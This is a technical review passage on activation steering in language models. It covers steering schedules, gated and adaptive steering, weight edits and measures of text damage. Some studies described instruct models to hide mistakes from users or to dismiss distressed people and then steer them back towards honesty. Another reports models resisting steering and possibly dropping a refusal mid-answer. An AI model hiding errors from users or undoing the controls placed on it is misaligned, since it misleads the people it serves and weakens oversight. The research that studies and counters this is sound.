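Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the effect of the cache directly, mainly on Qwen3 1.7B, a reasoning model that often breaks off with "Wait" to check a step. VERS adds a vector that discourages these checks. To build it, Vitenko trained one network to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn a description back into a hidden state. Vitenko then rewrote the descriptions to predict a continuation instead of a check, and converted both the original and rewritten descriptions back into hidden states. The differences between these hidden states make up the vector.

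The method edits only the tokens that end a paragraph, about 36 per answer, at a relative strength of 1. One test on 120 questions recorded how many paragraphs at each position in the answer opened with an expression of doubt.

| Paragraphs | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th to 15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
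| 16th to 20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st to 30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade. The text also did not deteriorate as the edits accumulated, at least by two simple measures, since repetition fell during the steered answers and paragraphs stayed about the same length. The last row is probably based on fewer steered answers than unsteered ones, because steering makes the answers shorter.

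For the cache test, Vitenko ran the same text, 789 steered answers to harder questions (1.93 million tokens), through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. About 1% of the tokens came directly after an edit, which typically changed their probability by a factor of 793. The edits could affect the remaining tokens only through the cache, and for these the median ratio between the two runs' probabilities was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of them and exceeded 10 for only 30 tokens.

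This is strong evidence that the cache mattered little here. It also suggests that the vector works by changing the first word of a paragraph, and that the rest of the paragraph follows from the text. But the test probably understates the cache's effect somewhat, because many tokens in a written calculation are nearly certain whatever the model has cached, so their probabilities can hardly change. A stricter test would look only at positions where several tokens were plausible.

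Editing every token might have quite different effects from editing only paragraph breaks, which make up roughly 3% to 5% of tokens by Vitenko's estimate. If attention were spread evenly, edited paragraph breaks would supply about that share of what an attention head reads. Late in a long, continuously steered answer, edited tokens would supply nearly all of it. Paragraph-break edits are also separated by dozens of unedited tokens. Vitenko cites other work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation. The VERS result doesn't contradict that finding, because the two schedules fill the cache so differently.

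Edits at paragraph breaks still work when they start late. In a comparison on 200 questions, VERS shortened answers by 49% when it started at the first break and by 44% when it started after 1,024 tokens. This makes sense if each paragraph's opening is a separate decision. Refusal is different, because the opening of the answer often determines whether the model refuses.

### Editing only between thoughts

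The idea of editing at paragraph breaks comes from earlier work on reasoning models. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to sort paragraphs of written reasoning into those that carry out a step, those that check one and those that switch to another approach. Their steering vector is the average hidden state at the breaks of the first group minus the average for the other two. They chose the break token because its hidden state summarises the thought so far and determines how the next one begins.

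They added the vector at every break with strength 1. The table gives their results on 500 competition problems, with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and with random sampling.

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy, unsteered → steered | Tokens, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Greedy | 67.0% → 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 |
| | Sampled | 79.9% → 81.6% | 4,021 → 2,976 |
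| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Greedy | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 |
| | Sampled | 89.7% → 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Greedy | 90.4% → 91.0% | 2,113 → 1,716 |
| QwQ-32B | Sampled | 91.1% → 92.5% | 3,650 → 3,160 |

The paper's headline result is an 11-point accuracy gain in the smallest model, but sampling without steering raised that model's accuracy by 13 points. Greedy decoding can trap a small model in a loop of checks, and steering may have helped mainly by breaking the loop. The reduction in answer length is much more robust. When Vitenko ran SEAL on Qwen3 1.7B with sampling, answers became 16% shorter, while accuracy fell by about one point.

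The main comparisons in SEAL and VERS don't include adding the same vector at every token, so these studies show that editing only at breaks can be enough, but not that it does less harm than continuous editing.

### Letting the strength fade

A schedule can also start strongly and weaken. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that a constant edit with an autoencoder feature could reduce the answer to a mathematics question to "Since Since Since". The remedy was a strength that falls with the number t of tokens generated so far:

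α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength falls from 400 at the first token to 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. Schedules that decay this quickly (k of 3 or 4) worked best, and slower decay gave lower accuracy.

Xie used base models, which often fail to reason step by step unless the prompt contains worked examples. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the last number in the output taken as the answer.

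| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| Fading edit | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| One extra word in the prompt, no edit | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| Eight worked examples, no edit | 27.2% | 69.6% |

Typing one extra word ("Since" for the smaller model, "to" for the larger one) worked almost as well as steering, and the two methods also gave similar results on three other sets of problems. Nearly all of steering's benefit therefore seems to come from its effect on the first word or so of the answer. In this case, a user could get the same result without access to the model's internals.

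For instructions such as writing entirely in lower case, Xie kept the strength constant, following earlier practice. This seems sensible because the model can break such a rule at any word.

### Skipping tokens at random

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, chose which tokens to edit at random. One method edited each token with probability p. The other used a single random draw to decide whether to edit the first 32 or 64 tokens of an answer or none at all. The vectors combined ten autoencoder features and were meant to make continuations less toxic, more fearful or sadder. Both methods used the strength that had worked best when every token was edited.

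In Llama 3.1 8B, editing half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For the two emotions, keeping over 75% of the effect required editing 70% of the tokens. The results for Gemma 2 2B show this difference in more detail. The effects are changes in the average probability, from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigns to toxicity or fear.

| Schedule | Tokens edited | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
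|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of answers | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of answers | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Editing a tenth of the tokens achieved almost half of the largest reduction in toxicity but only a twentieth of the largest rise in fear. The start of the answer also mattered more for toxicity. Extending the edits from 32 tokens to 64 barely reduced toxicity further but nearly doubled the rise in fear. Steering may only need to divert the answer to a toxic prompt early on, whereas it has to introduce an emotion into the answer to a neutral prompt and sustain it. Anyone choosing a schedule should therefore test each behaviour at several spans, because a span that is long enough for one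 may be far too short for another.

Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens edited, while the best steering strength fell. All the steered runs restored the hidden state's length, capped its component along the steering vector and penalised repeated words. These measures probably hid some of the damage from editing a large share of tokens.

The main missing comparison is between skipping tokens at random and editing every token more weakly, at equal total strength. Skipping half of the tokens halves the total edit, and so does editing every token at half strength. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the damage from a small edit grows with the square of its strength, so halving the strength everywhere would cut the damage to a quarter, while skipping every other token would cut it only to half. By this reasoning, many weak edits should do less harm than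 a few strong ones. A few strong edits can still work better if some tokens matter much more than others, as the first word of a refusal does, or if the effects of dense edits build up in the cache or the text. Random skipping does not target important tokens, so its benefits can't be credited to the skipping itself without this comparison.

### When the model restarts its answer

A steered model's own output can also lead it back to the subject. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while adding an unrelated autoencoder feature at every generated token. They tuned the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It wrote about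 standing and sitting, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The score rose from 0 to 75, though a misplaced reference to optics remained.

| Model | Answers with an explicit restart | Answers that improved after one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |

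Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. The rates count only explicit corrections, so they miss any unannounced return to the topic. Only one large model restarted often, and its size, design or training could be the reason. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak edits left little to correct and strong ones reduced the text to repetition. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the 70B model's restart rate to 31.7%.

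To separate the effect of the off-topic text from the effect of steering, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

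McKenzie and colleagues also tested what keeps a corrected answer on topic while steering continues. Steered continuations scored 8.7 on average with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant opening by the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the steered model's own correction. They conclude that relevant text explains about half of the recovery and that something else must explain the rest. Selection could account for part of the gap, because they drew the 447 corrections from answers that had already improved, while the other continuations were not selected this way.

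These findings suggest that errors in the text don't always grow, although more than 96% of the 70B model's steered answers showed no explicit, successful correction. They also give a reason to stop editing early when a brief edit is enough, since an unsteered model recovers better from a bad start. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model might also resist helpful steering, but they tested only irrelevant topics, so it is unclear how often a model would drop a kinder tone or a refusal partway through an answer. A test that scores only the opening would miss such a reversal, so it is worth reading some steered answers to the end.

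## Letting the strength depend on the input

A fixed addition shifts every hidden state by the same amount, including those that already show the behaviour. Suppose gloomy states average 4 along a cheerfulness direction and cheerful states average 10. Adding 6 moves the average gloomy state to the cheerful average, but it also moves the average cheerful state to 16, a value that ordinary text might never produce. Fading the strength over the answer doesn't solve this, because the strength then depends only on how many tokens the model has written. Adaptive steering instead computes the strength from the current input or hidden state.

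### Conditions, targets and gates

One way to do this is to steer only when a condition holds:

h ← h + αv if h·q > τ, and otherwise leave h alone

Here q is a direction that detects the situation, and τ is a threshold. q can differ from the steering direction v. If q detects harmful requests and v causes refusal, a question about the health benefits of yoga should score below the threshold and get an ordinary answer. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, works this way, but with a cosine in place of the dot product.

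Another way is to move the state to a target value t along a steering direction s of length 1:

h ← h + (t − h·s)s

With t = 10, a state at 4 moves up by 6, a state at 10 stays put and a state at 16 moves back by 6. This is the general edit of Karlekar and colleagues with the same desired coefficient for every state. (Spherical steering also sets a target, but for the angle.)

The third way is to learn the strength from examples, with a gate that has trainable weights w and a trainable constant b:

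h ← h + (w·h + b)s

The last formula includes several simpler edits as special cases.

| Edit | w | b |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 0 | α |
| Removing a component | −s | 0 |
| Moving to a target | −s | t |
| Learned gate | from training | from training |

Removal is therefore already a form of adaptive steering, since it subtracts more from states that lie further along the direction.

### Correcting only the states below a boundary

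Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) combined a condition with a target in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B harmful standing instructions, to hide a mistake from the user it had affected or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion.

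To find a direction, they had each model answer 50 training prompts under good and bad instructions and fitted a linear classifier to the average hidden states of the answers. The classifier supplies both the direction s and a boundary m between the two groups. Let ρ = h·s be a state's position along the direction, μ₊ and μ₋ the average positions of the good and bad answers, and σ₊ the standard deviation of the good ones. The paper compares three edits:

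Uniform: h ← h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)s

Target: h ← h + (μ₊ + ασ₊ − ρ)s, only if ρ < m

Mirror: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)s, only if ρ < m

In this example, the averages are 4 and 10, and the boundary is 7. The strength α is 1 for the uniform and mirror edits and 0 for the target edit. The edits move four states as follows:

| Position before | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9 | 12.9 | 10 | 7.1 |
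| 7.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

All three edits correct the average bad state equally well. The target edit changes abruptly at the boundary, moving the state at 6.9 by 3.1 and leaving the state at 7.1 unchanged. The mirror edit barely moves states near the boundary, so a slightly misplaced boundary does less harm.

The strengths that worked best were far larger than in this example. For honesty, the target edit used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations (σ₊) beyond the average good answer. This is less extreme than it sounds because σ₊ measures variation between whole answers, which is smaller than variation between tokens, but the target is still well outside the normal range for honest answers.

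Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of the normal coherence. A language model scored both from 0 to 100.

| Model | Edit | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| | Uniform | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| | Target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |
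| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 31 | 94 | 20 | 91 |
| | Uniform | 80 | 93 | 71 | 95 |
| | Target | 66 | 92 | 77 | 95 |
| | Mirror | 54 | 93 | 78 | 95 |

On single answers, the adaptive edits have no general advantage over uniform steering, which restored much more honesty in Qwen. The methods differ in how far they move the hidden states. Over the first 50 tokens of an answer in Qwen, uniform steering at high strength moved the average state about 50 standard deviations along the honesty direction and about 100 along the compassion direction. The target and mirror edits moved it by at most about 15 for honesty and hardly at all for compassion.

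These averages are surprisingly small, given how far past the boundary the target edit sends every state it corrects. Few tokens of the answer probably needed correcting, because the edits to the prompt had already produced much of the effect. When the edits were restricted to the answer, honesty in Llama reached only 38 to 42 with any of the methods, which supports this explanation. Steering the tokens of the harmful instruction probably weakens the instruction.

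The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 ten-turn conversations between a steered Llama and a simulated user in distress. All three edits kept the model compassionate, but its coherence declined under the uniform edit and held steady under the target and mirror edits. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the uniform edit, rose less with the target edit and stayed level with the mirror edit. In the five-turn honesty conversations, the model remained coherent under all three edits, although it again reused the most text from earlier turns under the uniform edit.

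This comparison somewhat favours the mirror edit, which started the compassion test with a coherence of 95 and a compassion score of 71, against 87 and 78 for the uniform edit. A weaker uniform edit might also have lasted better. The results give good reason to spare states that need no correction, but they don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the two edits had equal compassion scores.

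### A gate that detects and a gate that learns

A hard threshold treats a state just below the boundary quite differently from one just above it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a gradual gate. Their method, DSAS, multiplies an existing edit by a number g between 0 and 1:

h ← h + gαv, where g = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

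The gate lets through about 2% of the edit when θ·h + b is −4, half when it is 0, and about 98% when it is 4. Each layer has its own gate, a classifier trained to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. The method can also scale other kinds of edit by blending the original hidden state with the edited one in the same proportions.

The neutral text is a third set of examples, in addition to the two that define the steering vector. When steering away from toxicity, ordinary non-toxic text can serve as both the desired examples and the neutral set. Steering toward refusal requires a separate neutral set, because the desired examples are refusals. That set has to include many kinds of harmless text, since a gate trained only to distinguish harmful requests from refusals might respond unpredictably to a recipe or a line of Python.

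Toxicity labels normally apply to a whole text and don't mark which tokens make it toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore train each gate on the average hidden state of a text and apply it to single tokens. A gate that classifies whole texts well may be less accurate on single tokens. If a layer carries no useful signal, its gate tends to stay near 0.5 and applies about half the edit to every token, unless the user skips that layer.

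In its own tests, DSAS improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's other abilities. But it only learns when to steer, and the user still chooses the maximum strength α. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) trains the strength itself. It keeps the steering direction fixed and uses the learned gate (w·h + b)s at every layer. Training adjusts only w and b, by gradient descent on example answers, and ten answers per task were enough.

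The evaluation covered 11 tasks, including sentiment, refusal, translation and step-by-step reasoning, with 50 new prompts for each. The prompts did not mention the desired behaviour, so it had to come from steering. The table gives average accuracy with difference-of-means directions.

| Model | Constant strength | DSAS | Contextual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
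| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |

Contextual steering also beat constant strength with directions from two other methods, by as much as 21 percentage points, whereas DSAS ranged from about 5 points worse than constant strength to 3 points better. The test doesn't suit DSAS, though, because every prompt needed steering and the DSAS gate is designed to spare inputs that don't need it.

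Some of the gain from contextual steering may come from using different strengths at different layers rather than from adapting to the input. The constant-strength baseline used one α for all layers, even though hidden states differ in norm from layer to layer, while the learned gate can give each layer a different typical strength. The gains in the table combine both effects.

The gains also depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, with directions from one of the other methods, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% for step-by-step reasoning and from 58.5% to 79.5% for correct answers on MMLU. It rose only from 86.0% to 87.5% for positive sentiment, and fell from 95.0% to 94.5% for refusing unsafe requests. For these last two behaviours, a well-chosen constant strength is apparently good enough when every input needs the same steering.

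A gate can help steer sentiment when different parts of an answer need different treatment. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to copy a text into one field of a structured record and write two versions of it in other fields. Contextual steering made one version more positive and the other more negative, and left the copied text and the format intact. A constant strength cannot do this because its sign stays the same throughout.

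However, a flexible gate makes success harder to interpret. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering directions with random ones, average accuracy fell to between 23% and 36% at constant strength, but was between 47% and 72% with learned gates. In Qwen, a random direction with a learned gate was more accurate than the proper direction at constant strength (72% versus 65%). The gate can evidently encode much of the task by varying the steering strength, regardless of what the direction represents. Success with a learned gate is therefore much weaker evidence that a direction is related to the behaviour than success at constant strength.

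### Several behaviours at once

Gates are more useful when someone wants several behaviours together, such as a formal answer in Polish. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 126 pairings of a language with a behaviour in nine models. At every layer, they added one gated vector for the language and one for the behaviour. Their score combines success at both aims with the answer's relevance to the question.

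| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first in place | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Written instructions, no steering | 72.4 |

Separately trained gates do poorly together because each was trained on hidden states that contained no other edit. When both are used, the language vector changes the hidden state from which the behaviour gate computes its strength, and the behaviour vector likewise changes the language gate's input. Joint training lets each gate adjust to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made the two gates apply stronger edits at the same moments, but more often with opposite signs. Constant strengths that work well for two behaviours separately may not work well when both edits are active.

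Jointly trained gates also preserved more knowledge than constant strengths did. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests in two Llama models was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant-strength edits.

Gurgurov and colleagues train their gates with a penalty, λ(strength − α*)², that keeps the strength close to α*, the best fixed strength found by an ordinary search. Results were much worse without this penalty. So although they present learned gates as a way to avoid tuning the strength by hand, their gates refine a hand-tuned strength. The gates of Hsu and colleagues did not need one.

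### Adapting to the attention head

Some methods called adaptive don't adapt to the input. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revisits the attention-head method of Li and colleagues. It uses a small neural network to convert each head's activations into discrete codes, then scores the head by how well those codes distinguish true answers from false ones. It edits the 48 highest-scoring heads. In the adaptive version, each head's strength is the overall strength multiplied by the ratio of its score to the top score, so strength varies between heads but every question gets the same edit.

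The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 28.5% without steering.

| Overall strength | Li and colleagues' heads | REAL's heads, equal strength | REAL's heads, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 35.9% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 32.1% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| 20 | 26.1% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| 25 | 23.5% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
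| 30 | 21.9% | 33.1% | 35.6% |

At a strength of 20, the original method scores 26.09% and the adaptive version 42.84%. About 12 points of this nearly 17-point gap come from editing different heads, and fewer than 5 come from varying the strength between heads. A strength of 20 is also well past the original method's best setting. When each method uses its best strength, the gap is under 8 points, and varying the strength between heads accounts for nearly 5 of them. The sweep shows that a better choice of heads makes high strengths much safer, but it provides no evidence about adapting the strength to the input.

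### A weight edit that amounts to steering

A change to a model's weights can also act as steering whose strength varies with the hidden state. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5 0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

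Before the edit, the small model often got stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines until it ran out of space. Barry (2026) reports in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that 93% of the model's answers hit the 32,768-token limit before the edit and 33% did afterward. The edit seems to have reduced this looping rather than taught the model mathematics, and Astra could do little for another small model that rarely looped.

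Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. Astra had written short synthetic texts with and without repetition, used them to construct a direction for looping, and applied it to the matrices that produce the output of certain feed-forward networks. The equivalence follows from simple algebra. Such a matrix W turns the network's inner activations a into an output Wa, which joins the residual stream. Adding to W a matrix built from a direction d and a vector u changes the output to

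(W + duᵀ)a = Wa + (u·a)d

The new term pushes the residual stream along the fixed direction d with strength u·a, which is linear in the current activation. According to Barry, this helps because looping shifts the residual stream in a consistent direction, and the edited layers add a vector that points the other way. Because the strength is linear in the activation, the term can be stored in the model's weights, just as Li and colleagues could store their constant vectors in a model's bias terms.

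Seeing the edit as steering also suggested keeping Astra's direction and training the vector that determines the strength. Wang and colleagues did this and got better results. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own answers did.

The strength may not need to vary to stop the loops. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used gradients to choose and train a small number of weights in the same model. The most useful changes applied to entries of the hidden state that hardly vary from token to token, so these changes acted almost like constant vectors. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those entries. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but at 32,768 tokens Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with a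 half-strength version of Syed's raised the score to 62.2%, so the two probably help in partly different ways.

### What the extra parts cost

Adaptive steering seldom removes the search for a strength. Herbster and colleagues tried seven strengths for each of their adaptive edits, DSAS still has an overall strength to set, and the joint gates of Gurgurov and colleagues depend on a constant found by search. Hsu and colleagues avoided the search by training their gates. For Llama 3.1 70B, this took under four minutes per task, compared with almost three hours for testing constant strengths on generated answers. However, their method needs complete example answers, which are harder to collect than labelled prompts.

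Calculating the strength during generation takes little computation. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token in Llama 3.3 70B with or without steering, since each edit adds only a dot product and a comparison at one layer. Methods that set the strength by comparing steered and unsteered predictions need more computation because they run the model twice for every token.

Detection errors are the more serious problem. In Llama, many tokens of ordinary questions fell below the honesty boundary although they were not dishonest. The target edit therefore pushed them to its distant target, and accuracy on MMLU fell by 16 points, slightly more than under uniform steering. With the mirror edit, which used the same boundary, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. This is consistent with the mirror edit making smaller changes to states near the boundary.

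This error also complicates a striking result in the paper. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play a social deduction game and steered only the two secret impostors towards honesty. The other side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target edit and to 80% with the mirror edit. They attribute the change to honesty, arguing that these edits cause no measurable loss of ability. That is reasonable for the mirror edit, but the target edit lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so it may also have made the impostors play worse.

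When few inputs need steering, even an accurate detector can trigger it mostly on inputs that don't. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a detector turns on refusal steering for 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. It will steer 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones. That is far better than steering all 990 harmless requests, but a test set with equal numbers of each kind would make the detector look much more selective than it is in use. The detector's threshold should therefore be set on a sample with a realistic share of harmless requests.

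## Measuring damage to the generated text

A steered answer can show the intended behaviour and still be bad, so choosing a steering strength requires a measure of damage to the text. The two most common measures, perplexity and accuracy on multiple-choice tests, can both miss damage that would be obvious to a reader.

### How the text breaks down

Damage usually starts with word choice. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. When steered mildly towards negative sentiment, Qwen3 32B used the phrases "escalating stress" and "simmering resentment" to summarise a chat about homework and a bad job. The summary was fluent and covered the right events, but it was much gloomier than the unsteered one.

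At higher strengths, the model begins to follow the request less closely. Its summaries can contradict the source. For example, Llama 3.2 1B, steered towards positive sentiment, wrote that people had praised the airline Finnair for reassuring passengers after the MH17 disaster, whereas its unsteered summary described public criticism. In open-ended writing, the text tends to drift towards the target concept. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model responds to the prompt "Narrate a conflict" with a grammatical description of skating.

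Steering can make a model repeat itself. With carrots as the target concept, a steered SmolLM3 3B wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Grammar and formatting can also fail. Llama 3.2 1B, steered away from toxicity at a strength of −1.5, turned an article on energy bills into phrases like "the positive and the positive and the increasing appreciation of the warmth". At −5 it wrote little except the word "and", and at 5, steered towards toxicity, it repeated one swear word. At such extreme strengths, normalisation removes almost all of the prompt's influence.

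This order is only a tendency. The energy-bill summary at −1.5 shows forced vocabulary, neglect of the source, repetition and broken grammar at once. Toxicity steering can skip the milder stages, because the models wrote hardly any toxic text until the strength reached about 2, and by then the summaries were already badly degraded. Formatting can also fail while the model's reasoning still seems sound, as in one of the language-steering experiments described below.

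### Four models, sixty concepts

Macocco and colleagues compared several ways of controlling a model under the same conditions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 0.6B, 8B and 14B and SmolLM3 3B. The 60 target concepts included carrots, cheetahs, geography and golf, and another model wrote 400 sentences about each. The prompts were 100 generic requests, such as "Tell a story" and "Describe a place". For every combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens.

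Macocco and colleagues compared three steering methods with a written instruction and a light form of fine-tuning. The first method was contrastive activation addition. The second was a version of Li and colleagues' attention-based method that takes its direction from a classifier. In their own tests, Li and colleagues had found that this direction worked less well than the difference of means. The third, Linear AcT, learns a linear map that makes the activations of ordinary text resemble those of text about the concept.

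The language model OLMo 2 32B rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. To check its ratings, the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They also rated 200 continuations from a separate experiment on removing toxicity.

| Judge's score | Exact agreement with people | Kappa |
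|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 84% | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 85% | 0.62 |
| Following the instruction | 69% | 0.46 |
| Absence of toxicity | 86% | 0.86 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with partial credit for near misses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa is lower for fluency than for presence of the concept, although exact agreement is similar, probably because more texts received the same fluency score, which makes chance agreement more likely. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with one another on 30 examples that they all scored.

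The instruction-following score was the weakest. In 176 cases, the judge gave full marks where a person gave only 1. Many of these replies only elaborated on the prompt, for example by defining "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief".

In the base models, steering that successfully added a concept made the text substantially less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. Part of this loss came from repetition. Of the three methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced adding the concept with preserving fluency and relevance, but it did not avoid the trade-off.

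In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely increased the presence of the concept. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but only because most continuations were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. A high fluency score therefore means little without a behaviour score.

This resistance seems at odds with other researchers' success in steering many chat models. The task may explain part of the difference, since making a model bring up carrots in an unrelated story is harder than strengthening a behaviour it already shows, such as refusal. The steering strengths may explain more of it, since the paper describes a search for good fine-tuning settings but not for good strengths, and stronger edits might have worked.

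The same uncertainty affects the paper's finding that steering became less effective as the Qwen models grew. Braun and colleagues tried 11 strengths on each model and found that larger models were easier to control and were damaged less. A model that tolerates larger edits could look unresponsive in a test at a single strength.

Written instructions and fine-tuning were better than all three steering methods at adding concepts, and they produced more fluent text. To test removal, Macocco and colleagues built steering edits from 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones, then gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than instructions or fine-tuning did.

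However, the fluency scores come from the experiments on adding concepts, and the toxicity judge was instructed to consider only toxicity, so it could give full marks to harmless nonsense. Relevance scores could not make up for this, because the judge's safety training often stopped it from rating replies to the toxic prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that steering can remove toxicity, but weaker evidence that the text remains useful.

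### Why perplexity misleads

The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to a token, given the text before it. This is the inverse of the tokens' typical probability (their geometric mean). A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of one in four. The formula measures predictability, and two of Macocco and colleagues' examples show how badly that can differ from fluency.

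| Text | Perplexity | Distinct words ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times in a row | 4.29 | 3/18 = 0.17 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

The loop scores far better on perplexity than the question. Each token of the loop has a typical probability of about 23%, compared with 2% for the question. A loop is easy to predict after a few rounds, and it gets easier the longer it continues. Suppose that each word is one token, the first three words have a probability of 1% each, and every later word has a probability of 90%. The perplexity improves from 2.35 after 18 words to 1.20 after 180, even though the longer answer is worse for a reader.

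A single unusual word, by contrast, raises perplexity even when the sentence is fluent, as in a question about the sound of a carrot. The effect is larger in a short text. If all seven words of a sentence have a probability of 20%, the perplexity is 5. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.01% raises the perplexity to 14.8. In a text of 100 words, the same change would raise it only to 5.4.

Macocco and colleagues averaged each measure over the continuations for each of 48 combinations of model and method. Across these combinations, the judge's fluency score had a rank correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio, which is the ratio of distinct words to all words.

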